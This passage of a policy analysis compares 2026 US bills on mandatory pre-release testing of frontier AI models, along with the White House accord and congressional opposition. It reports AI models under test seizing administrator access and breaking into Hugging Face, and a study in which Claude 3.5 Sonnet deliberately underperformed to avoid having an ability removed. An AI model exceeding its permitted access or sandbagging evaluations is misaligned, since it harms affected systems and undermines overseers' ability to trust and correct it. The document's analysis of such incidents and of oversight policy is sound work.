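Faster warnings might have helped too. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July and identified the Mythos 5 case on 24 July. AISI put the same model on the live internet on 25 July, five days before Anthropic published its findings. A duty to alert other testers within hours could have warned AISI in time. The delay was longer in OpenAI's case. If OpenAI had been required to report the compromise its staff found on 5 July, an outside official could have asked why the tests restarted two days later.

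## How do the testing bills of 2026 differ?

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. By 23 July, members of Congress had introduced two bills that would require developers to open their models to outside testers. One, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, would make the National Security Agency (NSA) the tester. The other, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would use private organisations that the government would license and the developers would hire. In September Warner introduced another bill with Senator Brian Schatz, also a Democrat.

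### Three weeks at the NSA

Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), requires a company to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The company must supply the model's weights, configuration files and any software needed to run it.

The NSA already has a role in the voluntary framework under Trump's June order, which allows up to 30 days of early access. Warner's bill would keep the NSA involved but make early access mandatory, for a somewhat shorter period.

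The bill defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety. It has no compute threshold, so a small biology model could count, and the definition would not go out of date as training became more efficient. The drawback is that a company has to know what its model can do before it knows whether the law applies. The words "could be modified" make this harder, because someone could retrain almost any capable model for hacking.

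A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would work out how to test for the abilities that make a model dangerous. Its members would come from NIST, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, along with outside experts, some of them from AI companies. No seat is reserved for a health agency or the Energy Department, so the outside experts would probably have to supply most of the knowledge of biology and nuclear weapons. Companies would have to give the NSA access even if the board had not finished its work, and until it did, they would have to guess which models to hand over.

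The most practical idea in the bill is a secure test-bed at the NSA for companies that run critical infrastructure. A water utility could try a new model against copies of its own control systems before the public could buy the model, and fix whatever the model broke. The utility couldn't learn from a general hacking score which machines to repair. But the NSA would have to control access carefully, since each participant would be using a dangerous model early. The bill also requires the agency to draw on resources provided under Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

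*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes "an NSA-led mandatory pre-deployment testing process". The bill requires companies to give the NSA access to their models, but it does not list any tests that the agency must run on each model, and a company may release its model after 21 days whatever the agency has found. The NSA would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions".

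A company that failed to give access would owe at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. Anthropic took in $100,000 in revenue about every 47 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The attorney general would first have to warn the company and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company could sell the model without giving access until the warning arrived, and apparently owe nothing if it then complied. Most developers would worry far more about having to withdraw a popular product than about the fine.

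Warner's case for the bill, as presented in the framework, is that a few known models can find and exploit severe software flaws on their own, faster than people can, and that the government needs a way to learn what a model can do before its release. The capability described closely matches what Anthropic and AISI had reported about Claude Mythos Preview in April, but the framework names no model and cites no test.

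In his prepared speech, Warner drew on his experience overseeing the intelligence agencies to argue that the worst national security failures often come when officials recognise a threat but wait for a crisis before acting, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). He gave the speech on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, so he had written S. 5061 without it. The bill was one part of a package that, according to his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), covered infrastructure, competition, workers and security.

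*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, announced the August letter from five Democratic senators and called the government's responses to new models haphazard. This criticism supports putting a deadline and a named tester in law, as S. 5061 would do, but it doesn't help justify any particular test.

### Licensed private verifiers

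Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It turns one part of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets duties according to the developer's size:

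- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. It must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and register with the department. Each year it must pay an independent auditor to check whether it kept to the framework. A developer is large if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
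- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organisation.

The auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, while the verifier has the harder task of judging whether those promises and the company's other precautions are good enough.

A developer has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A company that had raised tens of billions from investors but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even with the world's most capable model. The Commerce Department could raise any of the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them to account for more efficient training.

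The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to the company's staff and systems. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the company and the department at the same time so that the company could not soften them first. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it planned to fix, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither S. 2938 nor the testing provisions of S. 5061 require anything similar.

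As in the June draft, the verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A model might cause a catastrophe by, for example, helping with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Nobody has an accepted method for weighing faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same evidence.

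The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk avoids one weakness of the Romney bill, whose baseline for dangerous help included whatever smaller AI models could already provide. The definition excludes a model's answer if the same information is public somewhere other than in an AI model, so a developer could not excuse its product simply by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice.

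The department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. Very large developers would have a year from the first licence to retain a verifier, and the first report might take another six months. Congress could therefore wait two years for a report on a model, even if the department licensed a verifier on the day it finished its rules.

### Who checks the verifiers?

Each developer would choose and hire its own verifier. Only a handful of companies are likely to be large enough to need one, so a verifier that offended a client could lose much of its income.

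The sponsors tried to counter this pressure. Licence applicants would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes this reporting requirement as a sign that the drafters remembered the lessons of finance.

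One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases hopes for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Licence rules provide some of that accountability, but the courts would provide very little. The bill protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it also means that a merely careless verifier could lose its business without having to compensate anyone.

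The department's own capacity is a more immediate problem. The bill gives most of the work to an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the official's duties, from writing the rules to reviewing incident reports, much of it due within 180 days. The bill authorises no money for the office. It lets the under secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to pay for the register. It doesn't mention CAISI, which the June draft would have funded.

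### The FRONTIER Act and the events of the summer

The FRONTIER Act has no findings section and mentions no incident. The printed text is time-stamped the morning of 22 July, less than a day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors had presumably settled most of it beforehand. But they had cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the shorter deadline as probably wise, given the week's news.

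Under the new deadline, OpenAI might have had to report an incident before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 10 July. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that models under test had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. A critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, and the exception for deliberate tests applies only to deceptive behaviour. If this was a loss of control, and if one of the models was above the threshold, the company's report would have been due by 8 July.

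An official who read the report immediately would have had about two days to ask questions. The official could also have ordered an extra assessment if the company already had a verifier. Officials probably would not have acted that quickly, particularly because the bill does not define "loss of control" and OpenAI's staff believed they had fixed the problem. Still, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have required a report.

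The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary issue an order restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could stop the model's training, internal use or sale, or limit the model to particular users. Limiting users suits a system like Mythos 5 better than the ban in the Romney bill.

The secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Disobeying either order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

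If the law had been in force in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, officials would have had to explain in writing why the models posed a catastrophic risk. A few software flaws and one piece of exploit code would have been weak evidence of such a risk. But a company could challenge a provisional order in court only by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before the company could seek ordinary judicial review.

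One clause is meant to prevent a repeat of June by making these orders the only way any official, including the president, can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid the clause by citing a lesser danger. The government gave Anthropic no details of its concern in June, which shows how hard it might be to establish the real ground for an order.

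### Warner's second bill and Cantwell's framework

On 24 September, Warner and Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026), the bill would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. Press accounts describe a safety board in the Commerce Department and access to models 45 days before release, more than twice the lead time in Warner's July bill.

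Those accounts differ on whether the board or the NSA would do the testing. Warner's earlier bill suggests how the two could be confused, since it gives the model to the NSA but has a Commerce Department board define dangerous abilities. The difference matters because a board of part-time members can set standards and review results, but would need laboratories and full-time staff to test a model itself.

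Warner told reporters that the issue seemed to have "arrived" over the previous two weeks, when employees of leading AI companies had publicly warned about their own products. Schatz argued in an interview that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Both men were making Romney's 2024 argument that Congress should act before the worst happened, though by September 2026 they could also have pointed to attacks on real companies. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, but Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

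Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, offered a more general plan in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) announces six principles to guide new laws and executive action on "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". Her emphasis had changed since February, when she and Todd Young reintroduced their voluntary testing bill and talked mainly about innovation and competition. The framework has no bill text, so companies can't tell what the principles would legally require of them.

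### The bills side by side

The table compares S. 5061 and the FRONTIER Act with S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of 2025.

| | S. 2938 | S. 5061 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Energy Department | NSA | Private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Capable of seriously dangerous tasks, or modifiable to be so | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; verifiers only for very large developers |
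| When access begins | On request, arguably from the start of training | At least 21 days before release | Within a year of the first verifier's licence, then continuing |
| What developers hand over | On request, code, training data, weights and design details | Weights and the software needed to run the model | Unredacted records, and access to staff and systems |
| Power to block release | Only if the developer fails to cooperate | None based on test results | Emergency order for an imminent catastrophic risk |
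| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day, after a chance to comply | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order |
| Effect on state law | No preemption clause | No preemption in the testing provisions | Overrides many state duties on developers |
| Party support | Republicans and a Democrat | One Democrat | A Republican and a Democrat |

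Developers might prefer the FRONTIER Act to the others, despite its larger penalties, because it offers them written procedures for an emergency and relief from state laws. The act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report safety incidents. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, enforce general laws that don't single out developers, and set rules for their own purchases. A state attorney general could also sue a developer for breaking the federal reporting and verification rules.

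The preemption clause does not make clear whether it covers existing state laws. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" measures that impose "new substantive obligations". The word "enforce" suggests that the sponsors meant to block existing laws too, but a state could argue that a duty already in its law is not new.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders in September to instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Their letter cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts, which is more specific evidence than either July bill's sponsors had offered.

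### A security agency, a civilian department or private verifiers

The choice of tester partly reflects the danger each sponsor has in mind. Warner worries about models that break into computers. The NSA employs professional hackers, knows what foreign governments are capable of, and can run classified tests, so it would be a good judge of a model like Mythos Preview. Its expertise is much less relevant to testing whether a chatbot can help a novice grow a virus.

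The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It collects intelligence by exploiting weaknesses in foreign computer systems, so a model that finds thousands of new weaknesses would be useful to it. Some of those weaknesses would be in software that Americans also use. According to Warner's framework, S. 5061 would have agencies review how the government handles AI-related software flaws. But that review would not give developers or the public a way to check what the NSA did with an early copy of a model.

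A civilian department has less reason than the NSA to keep flaws secret and can test for a wider range of dangers. The Energy Department has powerful computers and the nuclear expertise that the NSA lacks. Under S. 2938, it would have difficulty with money, staff and security.

Private verifiers would avoid some of these problems. They could pay the salaries that AI researchers expect, and the bill lets them hire specialist subcontractors for biology or cybersecurity. They could work on the developer's systems, so they would not need their own copy of the weights. They would also see the company's internal decisions, which an NSA team with only the model would never learn about. This matters because OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack and let the tests continue.

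The drawback is that the government itself would know less. Commerce Department officials could ask for the complete reports and supporting material, but they would be relying on someone else's tests, and a small office might not be able to tell a good test from a bad one. The bill lets them order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but they might lack the money and staff to judge the results.

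The proposals also differ on who decides what is safe. The advocacy groups wanted the government to set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act lets officials set minimum requirements for a company's safety framework, but the framework describes the company's own risk thresholds. If the minimum requirements are vague, a verifier could end up checking a company against standards that the company largely wrote. In mid-September senators were discussing another approach, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

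### Before release or throughout development

S. 5061 ties testing to a model's release date. This gives the NSA a nearly finished model and a clear deadline, and lets the government seek changes before customers get used to the product. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, so the bill would have required Anthropic to provide it by 19 May. With three more weeks, testers might have found the weakness that Amazon's researchers later reported, but US officials had already helped test the model before its launch and missed it.

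A testing requirement tied to a model's release doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps for itself. S. 5061 would not have required OpenAI to show anyone the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Nor would it require a company to show anyone a model that it used only to write its own software or design its next model, however dangerous the model was.

The FRONTIER Act directly addresses internal use. Every three months, large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal models, and verifiers would also have to assess those risks. Unlike S. 2938, the bill doesn't count access given mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so a company could get an outside evaluation before deploying a model.

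The FRONTIER Act does not require a verifier to examine each new model before its release. A company could receive its six-monthly report in January, launch a far more capable model in February, and wait until July for the next scheduled report. The company would have to publish its own risk assessment by the launch date. If the verifier concluded that new abilities had made its old findings invalid, it would have to issue a supplementary report within a week, but it might reach that conclusion only after the launch.

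The advocacy groups asked for examination before models are deployed "both internally and externally", and neither July bill fully provides it. Congress could combine the two bills by keeping the FRONTIER Act's continuing supervision and adding a short check before each major release. Developers would then deal with a verifier all year and a government tester at every major release. The extra burden would be easiest to justify for the very large companies, which release the most widely used models and can afford the staff. A small company with one unusually dangerous model would find it hardest to bear. Of the three bills, only S. 5061 would cover such a company without considering its computing power.

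## What do opponents say, and why has no bill passed?

On 29 September 2026, Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill he had introduced with Brian Schatz five days earlier, and Ted Cruz objected. The same day Donald Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of several leading AI companies, and six companies signed a voluntary promise to control their own models.

Opponents of the testing bills disagreed with the sponsors about who should run the tests, whether the law should require them, and what should happen to state laws. Few argued against all testing of frontier models.

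### The request and the objection

Warner had first planned to make his request on 24 September, Belmore reported that day. When he finally made it, the bill still had no number. It would have created a Commerce Department board to set enforceable standards and see new models before release. Warner told the Senate he had pared the bill down as far as possible. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said every senator he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Andy Kim spoke in support and cited the incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed.

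Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, did not dismiss the danger. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He gave four reasons for objecting to Warner's:

- It would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".
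- Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".
- Federal standards also had to deal with a growing patchwork of state laws.
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.

No other senator had to take a position, so the objection does not show how many opposed the bill. Warner probably expected to fail and wanted the refusal on record. Two days later he promised to keep pressing for the bill and said he expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

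### The White House accord

Trump posted the two-page agreement online that evening. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the agreement.

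Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that a company training and deploying frontier models should set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
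- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them

A separate team like the one in the second layer might have questioned OpenAI's decision to let its test continue before the attack on Hugging Face.

The outside evaluator has a narrower job than the testers in most of the bills. Finding that a company's filters and monitors work as designed does not establish that the model is safe to release. The evaluator reports to the company's board, whereas a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also report to the Commerce Department.

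The accord imposes no legal duties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. They note that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to. But the accord states that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws."

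In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

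### Can the companies police themselves?

Two weeks earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said they could slow down if they wanted to, without the government telling them to.

Recent events partly supported him. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April. The day before the White House lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model.

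Schatz answered Johnson's argument most directly in the Senate that day. He asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would put safety ahead of shareholder value, and said he was not doubting any particular chief executive or board. When reporters asked Trump a similar question, he said the companies deserved trust "Because they're outstanding people." That does not address Schatz's concern, because a conscientious executive who delays a product still loses customers to a competitor who does not, and the accord has no penalty for the competitor.

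A voluntary agreement also covers only those who sign it. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but Amazon is not among the six signatories.

Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, made a more careful version of the argument. He disagreed with Trump, who had called the danger a "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, and consequences for breaking them, and said Congress could then write some of the rules into law. He suggested certification like that used for the international quality management standards.

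This order has some merit because the companies know their systems better than any Senate aide. The accord would also give Congress a starting point, since a short law could make the accord's external evaluator compulsory and require the evaluator to report to the government. Tillis's plan depends on Congress eventually passing such a law.

Trump has also argued that he needs no new law. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The export controls he used against Anthropic in June suggest he is at least partly right about that power. But a president who can order a company to withdraw its best products is not leaving it to police itself, so the two arguments are hard to reconcile.

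Five days before that post, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups wrote to him about the voluntary framework under his June order. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they praised his efforts on AI but asked him to publish the framework, saying the process for reviewing frontier models had to be public.

Josh Hawley's criticism was milder. He told reporters he was glad the administration was already doing some informal testing, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" to make sure it continued. This is probably the easiest argument for a Republican to accept, because it presents a testing law as a way to preserve the president's own policy. On the day of Warner's request, Hawley also published an article in The Washington Post calling for mandatory testing before deployment for national security reasons.

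### What the developers ask for

The big developers have asked for more regulation than Johnson or Trump wants to impose. OpenAI published a plan for a federal law on 2 June 2026, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. In the plan, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that the federal government has abilities "that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to involve government testers, because a company cannot check its model's answers against classified information it is not allowed to see.

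By mid-July, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements.

These companies have commercial reasons to support such rules. They can afford tests that might ruin a small competitor, and a single national rule would be simpler for them than many state ones. A legal duty would also bind rivals who might otherwise save money by testing less. These reasons don't make the requests insincere, and the public shares the last one. But senators would be wise to also consult smaller developers before deciding who has to comply.

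People who call for "independent testing" also disagree about who should do it. The term could mean that the National Security Agency runs a model on its own computers, or that the developer hires a private firm to test it. In a September letter, a coalition asked for mandatory independent audits, which would rule out a purely voluntary system but still allow private auditors. Amodei signed the accord on 29 September and said the same day that the technology "has very real risks" and that the mechanism for dealing with them was still under discussion.

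### The unpublished Senate bill

Nobody outside the talks could read the bill with the most powerful negotiators. Aides to Thune and Klobuchar said the senators' new proposal built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that the two had got through committee in the previous Congress.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the bill's terms, which Reuters obtained from two Senate aides and two other people. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

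The power to block resembles the veto in Mitt Romney's December 2024 bill and goes further than S. 2938 or Warner's July bill, S. 5061. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The talks lost momentum quickly. On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described arguments over how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely route to a law that year. Thune said on 15 September that he would see "if it gets any traction". By the end of the month, the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election,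 according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### Losing ground to China

Johnson, Trump and Cruz all warn that regulation would help China. Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its advantage. None of the main testing bills would impose one. Developers could keep training new models under S. 2938, S. 5061 or the FRONTIER Act, although an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop the training of a particular model.

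The delay caused by a testing deadline is easier to estimate. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and has to give officials 45 days to test each one, as Warner's September bill would require. If the company does none of its own testing in that time, customers get every model 45 days later than they otherwise would. The delays do not accumulate, because the company can begin training the next model while officials test the last, so it still releases one every six months. In practice the company would do some of its own testing during the same 45 days, so the real delay would be shorter.

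Trump weakened the objection when he said on 29 September that the country was "leading by a lot", because a large lead would survive a delay of a few weeks. Two weeks earlier, Warner had argued in a PBS News interview that the United States could improve safety without losing the race (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

The objection that testing delays would help China is harder to answer when a bill is loosely drafted. S. 2938 sets no time limit on testing, so the delay could last far longer than 45 days. If Chinese spies stole model weights from a government tester, China would gain much more than it would from a delayed launch.

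The United States and China also share an interest in handling incidents involving AI, and they agreed to set up a channel for this during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Trump later played the agreement down, saying he had not wanted to do anything because the United States was ahead.

### Too much power, too quickly

Cruz's complaint about the Commerce Department has some basis. A board has a lot of control over an industry worth trillions of dollars if it writes the standards, examines the models and decides whether companies have complied. Officials could use that control to favour one company over another. A right to challenge decisions in court would reduce that risk, and the bill Cruz was negotiating reportedly included one.

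That bill would have let the government block models, so Cruz evidently accepted federal power over releases in principle. He objected to who would hold that power under Warner's bill and who could overrule them. Senators could settle both points by amendment.

The June export controls are the best answer to him because they showed that officials already have wide discretion. Blocking a testing bill leaves that discretion in place, whereas a well-drafted law could limit it by requiring evidence, written reasons and an appeal. Lori Trahan made a related point about her bill, the FRONTIER Act, saying it would put responsibility in the Commerce Department "where the public can see it" instead of inside the security agencies.

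Cruz was right that Warner's bill was rushed, but his complaint about haste is less convincing when applied to Congress as a whole. Five days is a short time to consider a law that would govern some of the world's largest companies, and unanimous consent would have allowed no amendments. But Romney's group had proposed a federal testing system in April 2024, and S. 2938 had been in Cruz's own committee for exactly a year. Cruz had also scheduled a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, for the weeks before the August recess, but cancelled it to concentrate on child safety. In mid-September he said the committee was working hard on another markup but needed agreement between the parties.

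His complaint about closed lawmaking is also awkward because he was negotiating an unpublished bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, was not in those talks, though she had previously given the negotiators feedback.

John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, attributed the delay to a short working period and other priorities, and did not expect a solution that would get a vote. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, when the industry's warnings were dominating the news. Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to postpone the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson did not commit to any legislation. After the White House lunch, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" and further deliberation.

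### State laws and the missing votes

The dispute over overriding state laws is separate from testing, but it has held up the bills as much as any other dispute. A member of Congress can support compulsory tests and still vote against a bill because it overrides state rules, while another can accept the tests only because of the override.

Cantwell holds the first position. On 15 September she asked the Senate for strong federal standards and "independent testing". She has also said she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. The same concern has made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. Many of them want more testing than the bill offers, so opposing it does not mean they oppose mandatory tests.

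Cruz is closer to the second position. He told the Senate that federal AI standards "must also address" the state laws, and he and the Trump administration have tried to override such laws for two years. The case for overriding them is strongest where states impose the same requirement in incompatible ways. A developer that must report one incident to several offices, in different formats and by different deadlines, spends extra money without making anyone safer.

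The advocacy groups propose a federal minimum that states could exceed. States could then protect people if Congress set weak rules or failed to update them, but companies would not get the single set of duties they want. Roll Call describes a compromise in Obernolte and Trahan's bill, which would override state laws on AI development for only three years. That might be too short to judge the federal system, because two years could pass before a verifier filed its first report. In that case, the state laws would be overridden for most of the three years with very little federal oversight to replace them.

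Neither party has 60 seats in the Senate, so supporters of a testing law need votes from both Republicans who insist on preemption and Democrats who distrust it. A stronger federal standard could win over Democrats such as Cantwell, but it would give more power to the sort of agency that Cruz criticised.

The supporters were also divided. By September they were promoting four rival bills as well as the unpublished one, and Roll Call found that none had enough support to advance. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Ted Lieu, another member of the party's leadership, was promoting his own AI Kill Switch Act, which requires no tests. Even a united group would have had to overcome opposition from Johnson, who controls the House floor and saw no need for a law.

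### After the November elections

In early October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that AI industry leaders, though welcome at the White House, were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. Democrats then won the midterm elections on 3 November. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of AI models.

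Schatz had wanted Congress to take up AI safety in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. In early December about four weeks of that session remained. Any bill still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Of the proposals for testing or outside evaluation, these would need reintroduction:

- with a duty to give outside testers access: Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, Warner's S. 5061, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and Warner and Schatz's September bill
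- voluntary: the TEST AI Act, the VET AI Act, and Young and Cantwell's S. 3952

The House's AI Security and Innovation Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would lapse at the same time.

Starting again gives the sponsors a small advantage, because they can correct the drafting without committee approval for each change. For example, Hawley and Blumenthal could add a time limit on testing, and Warner could specify who runs the tests. In any chamber with a Democratic majority, Democrats would also choose the committee chairs and control the schedule, so a single opponent such as Cruz could not keep a bill in committee.

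The president would still have to sign any bill. In early November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The first remark is consistent with his signing a modest law, perhaps one that made the September accord compulsory. If he vetoed something stronger, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

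## Do the findings support mandatory government testing?

The findings support giving government testers a legal right to examine frontier models. They give much weaker support for letting officials block a model because of its test results, as Romney's December 2024 bill would have done. No sponsor set out the full argument for compulsory testing in one place, but their letters and speeches imply five steps:

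1. A test found something dangerous in a model, and the test was sound.
2. The danger also exists outside the test.
3. Developers' own testing does not deal with it adequately.
4. A government tester would do better.
5. A legal duty would give that tester something that voluntary access does not.

The argument for mandatory testing depends on all five. A sponsor who establishes only the first two has shown that a model is dangerous, but not that a testing law would make anyone safer.

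Three findings challenge different steps in the argument for mandatory testing. In 2023 Gryphon Scientific found that chatbots could accurately answer almost all its questions about making a biological weapon at least some of the time, and Romney's group cited that work. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately failed arithmetic questions when a good score would have led its developers to remove the ability. No sponsor cited this result, though S. 2938 uses wording similar to Apollo's. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and Hawley and Blumenthal alluded to such incidents in their September letter.

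### From the test to the outside world

All three findings are reasonably sound as measurements. The biological one is weakest as evidence of a real threat, because a correct answer only helps an attacker who can act on it. RAND and OpenAI compared people with and without a chatbot and found that it gave little or no benefit. Later government tests have not supplied the missing evidence. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026 by CAISI, the federal testing centre, found that the Chinese model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. However, CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

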